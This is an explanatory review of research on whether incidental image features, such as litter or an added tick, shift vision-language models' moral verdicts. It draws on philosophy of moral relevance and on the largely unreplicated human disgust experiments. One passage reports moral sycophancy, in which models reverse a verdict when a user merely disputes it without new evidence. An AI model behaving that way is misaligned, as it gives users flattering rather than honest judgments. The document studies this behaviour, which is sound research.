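# Incidental visual features and the stability of multimodal models' moral judgments

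## What does it mean for an image to sway a moral verdict?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People can ask it moral questions, such as whether an act is wrong or which of two actions to take, and its answer is its verdict. In 2026 several research groups altered the images that accompany such questions, often in ways that should not matter, and recorded whether the verdicts changed.

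A woman finds a wallet on the pavement, keeps twenty dollars from it as her own reward, and returns the rest to the owner. A user uploads a photograph of the handover and asks the model whether she did wrong. In a second version of the photograph, the only change is that burst rubbish bags and food scraps have been edited onto the clean street. The rubbish is no evidence of whose money it was or whether the owner would have agreed to the reward. It is therefore an incidental feature, meaning a property of the image or setting that gives no reason for or against the verdict in the case being judged. It would be relevant if the user had asked who was littering. If the model answers "not wrong" with the clean street and "wrong" with the dirty one, and the rubbish made the difference, the image has swayed the verdict in the sense that concerns researchers.

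### How the model arrives at a verdict

Most vision-language models join two components. *MORALISE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaVA, a widely used open-source family, as a vision encoder combined with a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The picture is now a series of tokens, the units a language model processes, in the same sequence as the tokens of the question.

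The language model passes the whole sequence through many layers, in which each position can draw on information from earlier positions. At the end it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that only two answers matter, A for "not morally wrong" and B for "morally wrong", with logits z_A and z_B. The probability of B, as a share of the two, is then

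p(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_B − z_A))).

Equal logits give 50%. If B leads by 0.2, its share is about 55%; if it leads by 2, about 88%.

No step in this procedure separates the parts of the picture that show the act from those that show the street. The patches showing rubbish become tokens just as the patches showing the wallet do, and the model can use all of them to compute its answer. Training may have led the model to give the rubbish almost no weight in a question about money, but only a test can establish whether it did.

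Experimenters read off the verdict in one of three ways, and the choice affects what they are able to see.

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is forced choice. Lin and colleagues ask the model to evaluate "the morality of the behavior depicted in the input" and to reply with a single letter, A or B. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, so the model always writes the most probable token. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question and setting. Some answers fit neither letter. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) labels these "Undecided", and for one model, Qwen-VL-Max, they made up 7.35% of first answers on one set of photographs. These answers need to be tracked because if a dirty street turned "not wrong" into a refusal to answer, a count restricted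 to A and B would miss the change.

A second method measures the model's answer probabilities directly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, instruct the model to choose between A and B, cap the answer at three tokens and record the logits. A model may write the letter in lower case or in bold, so they add the probabilities of all the variants. They also ask each question twice, once with the options in each order, and average the results, because language models tend to favour an option for its position alone.

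The two methods can give different results for the same influence. Suppose the rubbish always moves the logits by 0.3 in favour of "wrong". In a close case, where "not wrong" led by 0.2, the probability of "wrong" rises from 45% to 52% and the printed letter flips. In a clear case, where "not wrong" led by 2, the probability rises from 12% to 15% and the letter does not change. Forced choice therefore shows a change only in the close case, while the probabilities show one in both. But measuring the probabilities requires access to the logits, which Shaw and colleagues give as one reason why they worked mainly with smaller models. Their experiments with pictures cover only three models, of 4 to 11 billion parameters.

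The remaining method is free text, in which the model answers in its own words and a person or a second program extracts the verdict. Shaw and colleagues use a similar method on posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. The model picks one of five verdicts and adds a short explanation, which a separate classifier checks for moral values. The distractors in that part of the study were text only. Free text is closer to ordinary use than a single-letter answer and can reveal considerations that a letter leaves out. But it is harder to score, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

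### Three kinds of experiment

Three kinds of studies, with quite different designs, are often cited together as evidence that images distort moral judgment. The wallet case can illustrate each kind.

In an attached-image experiment, the text contains the whole case and the picture is unrelated to it. For example, the user describes the woman and the wallet in words and attaches a photograph of a rubbish heap from somewhere else. Shaw and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with thirty photographs from the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS), in which volunteers had rated each picture for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Ten were pleasant (such as beautiful scenery), ten neutral (such as a wall) and ten unpleasant (such as garbage). The team left out people, animals and extreme scenes such as a nuclear explosion, then put each picture in front of short written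 scenarios that offer a choice between two actions. Shaw and colleagues use the term "moral distractor" for an emotionally toned picture or text added without changing the facts of the case.

Their prompt makes the design slightly ambiguous because it puts the sentence "Later, you see the scene in the image." between the picture and the scenario. A model could reasonably take this to mean that the scenario happens in the pictured place, which would make the garbage part of the setting rather than an unrelated sight.

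In an edited-image experiment, the picture shows the case, and the experimenter changes an incidental feature of the picture. The clean and dirty versions of the wallet photograph are one example. Another is a test by Liu and colleagues, who placed a tick or a cross in the bottom right corner of photographs of morally charged situations and asked for the verdict again. In a further test, which fits this category less well, they printed on the image a short invented background that a second model had written to make the act look acceptable or unacceptable. Liu and colleagues count this as a change that leaves the moral situation intact. But a sentence about the time, place or culture of an act can supply a reason for a verdict, even when the sentence is false, and a model that treats it as true makes a different kind of mistake from one that gives weight to a tick.

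In a format-change experiment, a model judges the same case once from a description and once from a picture. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in three forms. In text mode, the model reads a concise description. In caption mode, it first describes the picture in detail and copies out any writing in it, then decides from what it wrote. In image mode, it receives the picture directly. Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between text and caption modes to the extra information in the scene, and any difference between caption and image modes to visual processing itself.

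Only attached-image and edited-image experiments directly test whether an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, because the experimenter adds or alters one thing chosen for having no bearing on the answer. A format change alters many things at once. A photograph of the handover would show the woman's expression, the owner's clothes and perhaps the owner's reaction. The written version mentioned none of these, and some may be relevant. The model may also misread the picture. Yang and colleagues check that the models copy the writing in their images with more than 95% similarity, which rules out illegible text as the explanation but not a misunderstanding of the scene. A caption leaves out whatever the model did not describe. A gap between formats is a real inconsistency, but it does not by itself show that an incidental feature caused it.

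Verdicts can also change when the image stays the same. Rabby and colleagues show a model an image, obtain a verdict, then attach the same image again and dispute the answer without offering new evidence. On one set of photographs, the eight open-source models they tested reversed their verdicts in 33.5% of cases on average, and the five proprietary models in 7.3%. This instability comes from the conversation, so isolating an image's effect requires keeping the wording constant.

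The attached-image design has a precedent in psychological research on incidental emotion, which is a feeling that arises from one source and affects a judgment about something else. Shaw and colleagues place their work in the tradition of situationism, which holds that small features of a situation often explain moral behaviour better than character does. They cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Related work proposed the amplification hypothesis, which holds that disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher, though several findings of this type have since failed to replicate. The research on models mainly borrows the procedure of holding the case constant, varying the pleasantness of something beside it, and comparing the answers. A model need not feel anything for its verdict to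 shift, since the shift could equally come from associations in the training text between squalid places and bad behaviour.

### Where such verdicts matter, and the pictures used to test them

Shaw and colleagues mention content moderation, counselling and education as areas where language models already play a part, and Yang and colleagues point to household robots and autonomous vehicles. These examples are mostly reasons for concern about future mistakes, not records of deployed models making moral judgments. Research on the press provides a documented, large-scale use. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) trained a statistical model on the Socio-Moral Image Database, 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people had rated on scales including one from "blameworthy" to "praiseworthy". They used the model to estimate moral ratings for New York Times photographs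 from 2010 to 2018, drawn from a collection of more than 466,000 without human ratings, and compared the estimates across news topics and world regions.

Their system predicts a rating rather than answering questions, but it uses the same kind of image encoder as the vision-language models above. If its ratings responded to dirty streets in themselves, a region that newspapers often photograph in poor weather or disrepair would score worse regardless of what the people in the pictures were doing. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of colour. The system's predictions accounted for 67% of the variation in people's morality ratings with colour photographs, and 62% with the same photographs in greyscale. Zhu and colleagues conclude that colour acts as a moral stimulus for the encoder, as it does for people. But colour may simply make blood, fire or a uniform easier to recognise, in which case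 it would be carrying relevant information.

Researchers who want verdicts on particular acts use other image sets, most often Moralise, which Lin and colleagues built from real photographs found through Pinterest, Reddit and Google and paired with short texts. It covers 13 moral topics, including harm, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and contains both violations and morally neutral pairs. Annotators, all graduate students in fields related to machine learning, filtered out images that might be AI-generated. A label was kept only if at least 83% of them agreed on it; two senior annotators settled the rest or discarded the pair. Models do fairly well on the basic question of right and wrong. Three proprietary models matched the human label in 88% of cases on average, and sixteen open-source models did so in 84%.

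The reported size of Moralise varies. Lin and colleagues give 2,481 pairs for the published benchmark in their 2026 conference paper, as does the earlier preprint, *Moralise* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one that made the set, report 2,566 pairs for their experiments and refer to a different online repository. Rabby and colleagues count 2,528 images and use the 1,264 that come without captions. The copies online probably differ from the set in the original paper.

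Two other sets use artificial pictures. MM-MoralBench contains 4,640 synthetic image-text pairs, from which Rabby and colleagues chose 600 images that can be understood without text. The Moral Dilemma Simulation, which Yang and colleagues made for their format comparison, generates 84,240 samples in the style of a sandbox video game, with a description of the dilemma written into the image. Its makers can change one attribute at a time, which is difficult with real photographs because a different street usually means different light, weather and passers-by. One sample in the *Dataset Card for Moral Dilemma Simulation (MDS)* shows a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a yellow arrow marks the person who must act, a white unemployed man.

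Moralise has the advantage of labeling whether each violation lies mainly in the text or mainly in the image. When a job candidate lies about their skills in an interview, only the text conveys the violation, so the photograph could change a good deal without affecting the verdict. When the image conveys the violation, editing the background might remove the evidence that the act was wrong. The label does not cover individual parts of a photograph, so whoever edits one still has to decide, picture by picture, which features are incidental.

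## When is a visual feature irrelevant to a moral verdict?

An experimenter who edits rubbish into a photograph and expects the same verdict is already making a moral claim, namely that the rubbish gives no reason to judge the act differently. A simple criterion makes this claim precise. Let R stand for the morally relevant facts of a case, Z for some other feature of the picture, and V for a rule that turns the case into a verdict. Then Z is incidental when

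V(R, Z) = V(R, Z′) for every justified V,

where Z′ is an altered form of the feature, such as a clean street in place of a dirty one.

The phrase "every justified V" allows for disagreement about the case itself. One person may think the woman who kept twenty dollars from the wallet did wrong because the money was not hers, while another may think it was a fair reward. Both positions are defensible, but neither person could defend changing sides because of rubbish on the pavement. Experimenters can therefore call such a change unjustified without first deciding which verdict is right, so they can use dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree.

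Someone has to decide which morally relevant facts belong in R before using the criterion to sort the remaining features, and that decision is itself a moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues checked their moral distractors by hand, but they call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual" and say they cannot validate it for every purpose.

### When the background is evidence

The formula also assumes that the judge knows R. Someone looking at a photograph usually does not, and has to infer the relevant facts from what is visible. A feature with no moral weight of its own can then justify a different verdict by making a relevant fact more or less likely. The criterion needs a second condition to cover this:

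P(R | E, Z) = P(R | E, Z′),

where E is everything else the judge knows about the case. In words, swapping the feature must leave the probabilities of the relevant facts where they were.

The rubbish in the wallet case meets both conditions, because there is no reason to think owners are less willing to give a reward on dirty streets than on clean ones.

The same burst bags and food scraps become evidence if they are on the floor of a flat where a man is looking after a toddler, and the question is whether he is taking proper care of the child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 such photographs show a neglected child, and that rubbish like this appears in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 photographs with rubbish, 60 show neglect, so seeing the rubbish raises the probability of neglect from 10% to 25%. It is therefore reasonable for a judge to become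 more worried, but not to conclude that the man is neglecting the child, since three in four of the children photographed with rubbish are not neglected. The judge could also have the frequencies wrong, for instance by mistaking signs of poverty for signs of neglect.

A teacher lets a class of five-year-olds run barefoot in a yard, and in one version of the photograph broken glass lies all over the ground in plain view. Here, by contrast, the feature belongs in R itself, because the teacher's decision is wrong due to the danger the glass poses to the children, not some further fact that the glass is a clue to. The same glass would be incidental if it were added to the pavement beside the wallet.

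Whether rubbish or glass matters depends on the question and the people in the scene, even when the pixels are identical, so a researcher cannot label either one "irrelevant" once and apply that label to every image. The accompanying text can also change whether a feature is relevant. If the user adds that a social worker visited the flat an hour ago and found the child well fed and safe, the rubbish adds little evidence about the man's care.

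Evidence can also have more influence than it deserves. Courts have long faced this problem with gruesome photographs, which may show how a victim died but also anger the jury. For such features, the useful question is how much they should change the verdict.

### Three legitimate routes from image to verdict

An image can properly affect a moral verdict by providing evidence about the case, by giving information about the asker's situation, or by conveying something the sender meant to say. Someone defending a model could try to excuse any shift in its verdicts on one of these grounds, so such a defense is worth accepting only if it could be shown to be wrong.

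A visual feature might be relevant as evidence about the case. Someone defending a model that condemns the woman on the dirty street might argue that dirty streets are more common in poor areas, so the owner is more likely to be poor, and that keeping a poor person's money is worse. This argument is not absurd, and an experimenter can test it. If it is right, the shift in the verdict should disappear once the text states that the owner is rich. But by the same reasoning, the finder may also be poor and so have a better excuse for keeping the money. It is therefore unclear why the rubbish should push the verdict towards "wrong".

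The size of the shift is another check, because a weak clue cannot justify a large change, whatever explanation accompanies it. In the flat, rubbish was three times as common with neglect as without it, which justified raising the probability of neglect from 10% to 25%. Raising it to 40% would require rubbish to be six times as common.

Information about the asker can matter because some circumstances excuse people from ordinary duties. A user who asks whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding, and attaches a photograph of their own leg in plaster on a hospital bed, has given a reason for leniency. When Shaw and colleagues chose short stories as text distractors, they removed those about emotionally extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could plausibly excuse a person from their usual duties.

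Shaw and colleagues found speculation about the user in the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, even after a milder story about a roommate who did not value cleanliness. The reasoning included guesses that the experience might influence the user's decision and that the user might be in a bad mood. These guesses may be fair, but they bear on what the user is likely to do, while the verdict concerns what the user should do. One of the study's clear-cut scenarios offers a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Irritation with a roommate could help explain why someone ignored the victim, but it would not make that acceptable. A bad mood may be a reason for a gentler tone, but facts about the user justify a new verdict only when they change what others can fairly expect of that person.

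Finally, a picture can be relevant because of why the sender attached it. People rarely attach a picture for no reason. A guest who asks "Was I wrong to leave without paying?" and adds a photograph of a filthy hotel room means that the state of the room was the reason for leaving. A model that ignored the photograph would misunderstand the question. This complicates experiments with unrelated pictures, because a model that receives a photograph of garbage before a dilemma may reasonably treat the two as connected.

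One can test an appeal to the sender's message by writing out a sentence the sender could have meant and asking whether it would change the verdict if the sender had typed it. This is easy for the hotel room. Another dilemma in the study concerns a relative's wish for assisted suicide. If a photograph of garbage precedes the question about it, it is hard to think of a sentence that would change the verdict. The appeal also fails when nobody chose to include the feature, as with litter that happened to be in the background of a snapshot.

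In each case, someone defending the new verdict has to name a particular fact, show that the image supports it, and show that it favours that verdict. Saying that the picture might have been relevant is not enough. Experimenters can then state the named fact in the text and see whether the shift disappears.

### Hare, Dancy and the idea of a fixed list

It would be useful to have a permanent list of visual features that should never change a model's moral verdict, such as litter, lighting and border colour. Whether such a list could exist depends partly on how moral reasons work, which is an old dispute.

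The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare defended universalizability, the requirement that anyone who calls one act wrong and another not wrong must accept that there is a relevant difference between them, and must treat that difference the same way in other cases. In an example from the online profile *Richard M Hare*, you cannot consistently say that I would do wrong by breaking a promise to you, but that you would do nothing wrong by breaking the same promise to me in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed.

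Universalizability is a weaker requirement than it may appear. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, presents it as a thesis of logic from which "nothing substantially moral follows". A model that judged finders more harshly on every dirty street, whoever they were, could satisfy it by following the principle that keeping found money is worse near rubbish. That principle is bad, but not inconsistent. In his earlier book *The Language of Morals*, in a passage reproduced as Peped's *Extract 6*, Hare writes that the purpose of moral principles is to tell us which effects of an act are more relevant than others. A follower of Hare could therefore draw up a fixed list of irrelevant features, but would have to defend each entry with a moral argument. Universalizability by itself would rule out only a model that judges like cases differently, such as one that condemns a finder near rubbish today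 and excuses another finder near the same rubbish tomorrow.

Jonathan Dancy rejects the idea that moral thought needs such principles. His position, moral particularism, rests on what he calls holism about reasons. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who believes a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks the same is true of moral reasons. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the act is a protest against an unjust law. He extends the point even to virtues, arguing that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without being any better for it.

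Dancy directed much of this against Hare, whom he read as holding that a reason in one case must be the same reason in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that this reading is open to objection. Hare's logical thesis appears compatible with much variation, because a person can universalize a complicated principle as well as a simple one.

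If Dancy is right, no list of irrelevant features can be permanent, because any entry might matter in some case nobody has imagined. But when a feature counts in one case and not in another, he holds that some other difference between the cases must explain why. Dancy distinguishes reasons from enabling conditions, which are facts that allow something else to be a reason. A promise is a reason to act, for example, but it might not be if it was made under duress. The absence of duress is an enabling condition rather than a further reason. Similarly, the toddler's presence in the flat is not a reason to blame anyone, but it allows the rubbish to count against the man.

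Critics of this view have a serious worry that also applies to the three routes. People acting in bad faith can always find some difference between two cases and use it to justify an exception. Dancy replies that the cure is better judgment, meaning another hard look at the reasons in the case. He admits that judgment is fallible, but says principles are too. His reply is reasonable advice for a person, but it gives little help to an experimenter, who has to decide before the test which changes of verdict will count as errors.

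Some positions fall in between. In the first half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a weak particularism on which some considerations vary in how they count and others do not. Other philosophers, building on W. D. Ross, hold that a small core of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, stays fixed, while the many duties derived from them change with the circumstances. In Dancy's illustration of this view, a father has a duty to go to London today only because he promised his son a visit.

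The dispute matters less for pictures than it might seem. Even a strict believer in principles, whose list of relevant facts is short and permanent, has to infer those facts from what is visible, and the value of a visual clue varies with the scene. Rubbish can be evidence of harm in a nursery but have no bearing on the wallet case. Hare's side can still hold that the list of relevant facts is fixed, but on either view no fixed list of irrelevant visual features will work, so researchers have to justify each pair of images separately.

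Both sides also accept that different verdicts on two cases are justified only if the cases differ in a relevant way. Dancy writes that everyone agrees on this. The requirement is stronger than supervenience. Most philosophers accept that principle, which holds that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. A clean street and a dirty one do differ in a non-moral way, so supervenience alone would not show that anything was wrong with a changed verdict. The two sides still disagree about how much the judge must be able to explain. A believer in principles may demand a general rule that separates the cases, while a particularist may accept a reason specific to them, or require only that such a reason exists.

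### How researchers test models for relevance

In "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models", published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues make relevance central to moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, explains that their main distinction is between moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that remembers the standard answer to a famous dilemma can therefore perform well without being competent.

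One obstacle to testing is what Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this as the idea that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including non-moral and morally irrelevant ones. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose building test questions with a range of replaceable details, some relevant and some not, and checking whether a model can tell which are relevant.

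Even the date can be relevant to a moral verdict. A lie told on 1 April may be a joke that the listener half expects, while the same lie told on 2 April may not be. The date matters in this case because it bears on what the listener expects, so a test designer would have to rule out such connections before treating a date as neutral.

Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures. This variation makes it harder for a feature to be irrelevant under "every justified V". Some people would see nothing of moral interest in a photograph of a visitor wearing shoes indoors, while others would see a clear act of disrespect. If even one justified moral outlook treats the shoes as relevant, they are not incidental under the criterion. For a clean test, researchers can choose features that no serious outlook would treat as relevant, though this leaves many harder cases untested.

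Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, used text-only stories to test directly whether models can pick out the relevant features of a situation. In a prompt printed in the extended version, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), they asked models to list up to five morally relevant features of a short story, with weights that add up to 100. They also asked why each feature matters, what the character should do, and what further information would help.

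In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took twelve stories from published research and collected answers from six language models and from members of the public. A separate group of 590 people compared answers two at a time and chose the better one on each of five skills. The researchers used these choices to score each model relative to the human answers, with zero meaning equal. Four of the six models beat the humans at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58% of direct comparisons.

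Editors of published stories have already kept the important details and dropped the rest. Kilov and colleagues give the example of an injured person on the street. Passers-by notice the injury at once and disregard the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes, but a written dilemma often leaves out these irrelevant details. For the second experiment, they used twelve stories from an unpublished collection, with relevant features mixed with irrelevant ones and morally loaded words removed. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

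The models no longer identified relevant features significantly better than the public did, and three did significantly worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). Claude had been ahead in the first experiment, at 0.14, so its expected share of wins against the human answers fell from about 53% to 41%. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons for the features or at reaching a clear conclusion, which suggests that the difficulty was in identifying the relevant features.

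This is useful evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail. The new stories were also unfamiliar to the models and used less loaded wording, and either change could have lowered the scores. Kilov and colleagues selected the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer, which favoured the humans. The scores reflect the preferences of ordinary readers, and style may have influenced them. The philosophers did no better than the public, so either their training did not help with these stories or the judges did not recognise that it had. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

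In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that current evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments and may miss skills needed in real use. Photographs require the skill examined in the second experiment, identifying the relevant features, because a camera records the litter along with the wallet. But asking a model to name the relevant features doesn't show which features affected its verdict. A model could leave the litter off its list and still answer "wrong" more often when the litter is there.

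## Did unrelated feelings change people's moral judgments?

The surest way to learn whether a feature affects a moral judgment is to change the feature and see whether the judgment changes. Psychologists have tested people this way for two decades, most often with disgust. They make volunteers feel sick with something unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell in the room, and then ask how wrong an act was. Larger and more careful tests have mostly found little or no effect. The early experiments reported clear effects, and researchers who test models with unpleasant pictures still cite those experiments.

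### Three hypotheses about disgust

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) distinguishes three hypotheses about disgust and moral judgment. The amplification hypothesis is that unrelated disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The elicitation hypothesis is that judging an act immoral makes people feel disgust. The moralization hypothesis is that unrelated disgust is enough to make people condemn an innocent act.

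Suppose someone is judging the woman who kept twenty dollars from the wallet. If elicitation is right, deciding that she did wrong may make the judge feel a little sick. If amplification is right, a judge who already feels sick because of a bad smell will judge her more harshly. If moralization is right, the same judge might even find fault with a woman who returned all the money.

Of the three hypotheses, elicitation has the most support. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving". Such results are open to dispute because in everyday speech "disgust" partly means anger. Even if they hold, they show only that a feeling can follow a moral judgment. The other two hypotheses concern whether an unrelated feeling can change a judgment.

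Psychologists cared about the answer because they disagreed about what produces moral judgments. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field until about 1990, thought they came mainly from reasoning. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that a quick intuition, often an emotional one, usually comes first and that reasoning mostly supplies a justification afterwards. If a bad smell could make theft seem worse, that would be good evidence that feelings help cause moral judgments.

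Disgust seemed to offer a cleaner test than other emotions. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so an angry participant has already started to condemn someone. Rotten meat disgusts people even when nobody has done anything wrong. If this kind of disgust made moral judgments harsher, the feeling itself would seem to be responsible.

### The founding experiments

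Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d:

d = (average rating with disgust − average rating without) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. A d of 0 means no difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen disgusted person judges more harshly than a randomly chosen control in about 53% of pairs. For a d of 0.4 the figure is 61%, and for a d of 1.1 it is 78%. Hedges' g, which some of the later papers use, is nearly the same measure with a correction for small samples.

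Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised highly susceptible people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and rated the acts as more immoral when the story contained their disgust word. Landy and Goodwin put this effect at d = 0.53 in the first experiment, with 45 people, and 0.25 in the second, with 63. The second experiment also included a story about a student who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. The disgust word made even this behaviour seem worse (d = 0.81), and this result became the best-known evidence for moralization.

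Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues published four more experiments in 2008, in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*. In the first, they released a novelty "fart spray" near some participants, who then judged a range of acts more harshly than people in clean air did. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.75, with 120 people). In the other three, participants sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting public toilet.

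In the last three of these four experiments, disgust had an effect only among people who scored high on private body consciousness, a questionnaire measure of how much someone notices their own bodily sensations. Reviews still often list all four as successes. Across all participants, Landy and Goodwin calculate effects of 0.13 for the desk, 0.04 for the written memory and 0.27 for the film. The desk experiment had 43 participants, so dividing them by condition and questionnaire score leaves about eleven people in each group, too few to establish that disgust affects high scorers but not low scorers.

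In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported the most dramatic result. They gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive remedy), berry punch or water, and told them that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. The participants then rated six acts, including shoplifting, a politician taking bribes and a man eating his dead dog. The researchers excluded three people who had guessed the study's purpose, which left 15 in the bitter group. This group judged the acts much more harshly than the water group (d = 1.09) and the punch group (d = 1.22). The effect appeared to be strongest among the 19 political conservatives.

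Also in 2008, Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey tried to make people more lenient. They had 40 students unscramble sentences that contained either neutral words or words about cleanliness. In a second experiment, 43 students watched the *Trainspotting* scene, and half of them then washed their hands. Both the cleanliness words (d = 0.60) and the hand-washing (d = 0.85) seemed to make verdicts milder, although the result for the words fell just short of statistical significance.

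### Pooling the studies, including the unpublished ones

With samples this small, publication bias can make a literature look convincing even when there is no effect. In a study with 20 people in each group, a difference must reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is zero, many laboratories run such a study, and journals accept only significant results in the expected direction. Every published study will then report an effect of at least that size, while the studies that found nothing go unpublished.

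Landy and Goodwin asked researchers for unpublished data and combined 50 experiments, 31 published and 19 unpublished, in which participants felt disgust from an unrelated source before or while making a moral judgment. The average effect was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), which accounts for 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The published studies averaged d = 0.17 and the unpublished ones d = 0.03.

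They also looked for signs of missing studies. If none are missing, the results of small studies should scatter evenly above and below the average. In the published literature, they were mostly above it. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many studies would be needed to restore the balance and recalculates the average as if they existed. It added ten studies, and the published average fell from 0.17 to −0.01.

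This correction is an informed guess, because small studies may report larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as stronger smells or closer supervision, and trim-and-fill cannot distinguish this from bias. The corrected estimate's margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a very small effect is still possible. The unpublished studies are better evidence in one respect, because their average doesn't depend on filled-in studies. That average, 0.03, is also close to zero.

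Even the 0.11 may be too high, because the methods used to induce disgust may also make participants blame someone. Someone watching the toilet scene may disapprove of the drug addict, and someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. That blame could carry over to their judgments of the stories even if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects nearly all the experiments, since most of them expose people to something nasty without warning. They treat 0.11 as an upper limit. They calculate that a study would need about 1,300 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

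In the combined data, the effect of disgust was about the same for purity violations, such as breaking sexual or food taboos, as for other wrongdoing (0.10 and 0.11). Some earlier papers had reported that disgust affects only judgments about purity.

How experimenters produced the disgust mattered more. Tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.13 for things people saw and 0.04 for things they imagined or remembered. But only a few studies, including the bitter-drink experiment, had used tastes or smells.

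### The reply from Schnall and colleagues

Schnall and her co-authors replied in 2015 that Landy and Goodwin had confirmed most of her group's findings and then drawn the wrong conclusions. They emphasized the larger effect of taste and smell, and argued that incidental disgust affects moral judgments when people do not connect the feeling with its source. People who know that a drink made them queasy can set the feeling aside, while people who do not may take it as a sign that the act is wrong. On this account, averaging over all methods and participants hides the conditions under which the effect occurs.

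The idea is reasonable, and it explains why some failed experiments might not count against the hypothesis. In a pilot study, Schnall and colleagues found that plunging an arm into a gooey substance made no difference to people's judgments. They suggested that the source of the disgust had been too obvious, but the same could be said of nearly any failed experiment. Landy and Goodwin point out that no result could count against the hypothesis unless somebody specifies in advance how much disgust is too much. They also observe that few sources of disgust are more obvious than a horrible drink one has just swallowed, yet the drink had produced one of the largest effects on record. In their formal reply, Landy and Goodwin describe their original conclusions as "tentative, but appropriate".

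In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues published the large taste experiment that this exchange needed, *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Eleven student-led teams at eight universities in the United States and Europe repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people, about twenty times the original number. They used the same six stories, and each team registered its plan in advance. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water and 2.0 for the sweet drink.

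On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The pooled effect of the bitter drink was g = 0.10 compared with water (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.26) and g = −0.05 compared with the sweet drink (−0.19 to 0.09). Both are far below the original effects, which were above 1, and significantly below 0.5, roughly the effect size that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting. Conservatives did not appear especially susceptible, though only five of the eleven teams had enough conservatives for the comparison.

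Ghelfi and colleagues asked participants in eight of the studies what they thought the experiment was about, and 42% had guessed the hypothesis at least in part. Among those who had guessed none of it, the average harshness of judgment was 72.4 after the bitter drink, 72.2 after the sweet drink and 67.9 after water. The difference between the bitter drink and water partly favours Schnall's side, because one would expect it if the effect depends on not knowing where the feeling comes from. But the sweet drink, a pleasant fruit punch, cannot have made verdicts harsher through disgust. If the difference from water is real, it seems to come from drinking something with a flavour.

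The claim about body consciousness also failed to replicate in a 2016 study that David Johnson and others designed to test it. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, the study found that people who notice their bodily sensations were no more affected than anyone else.

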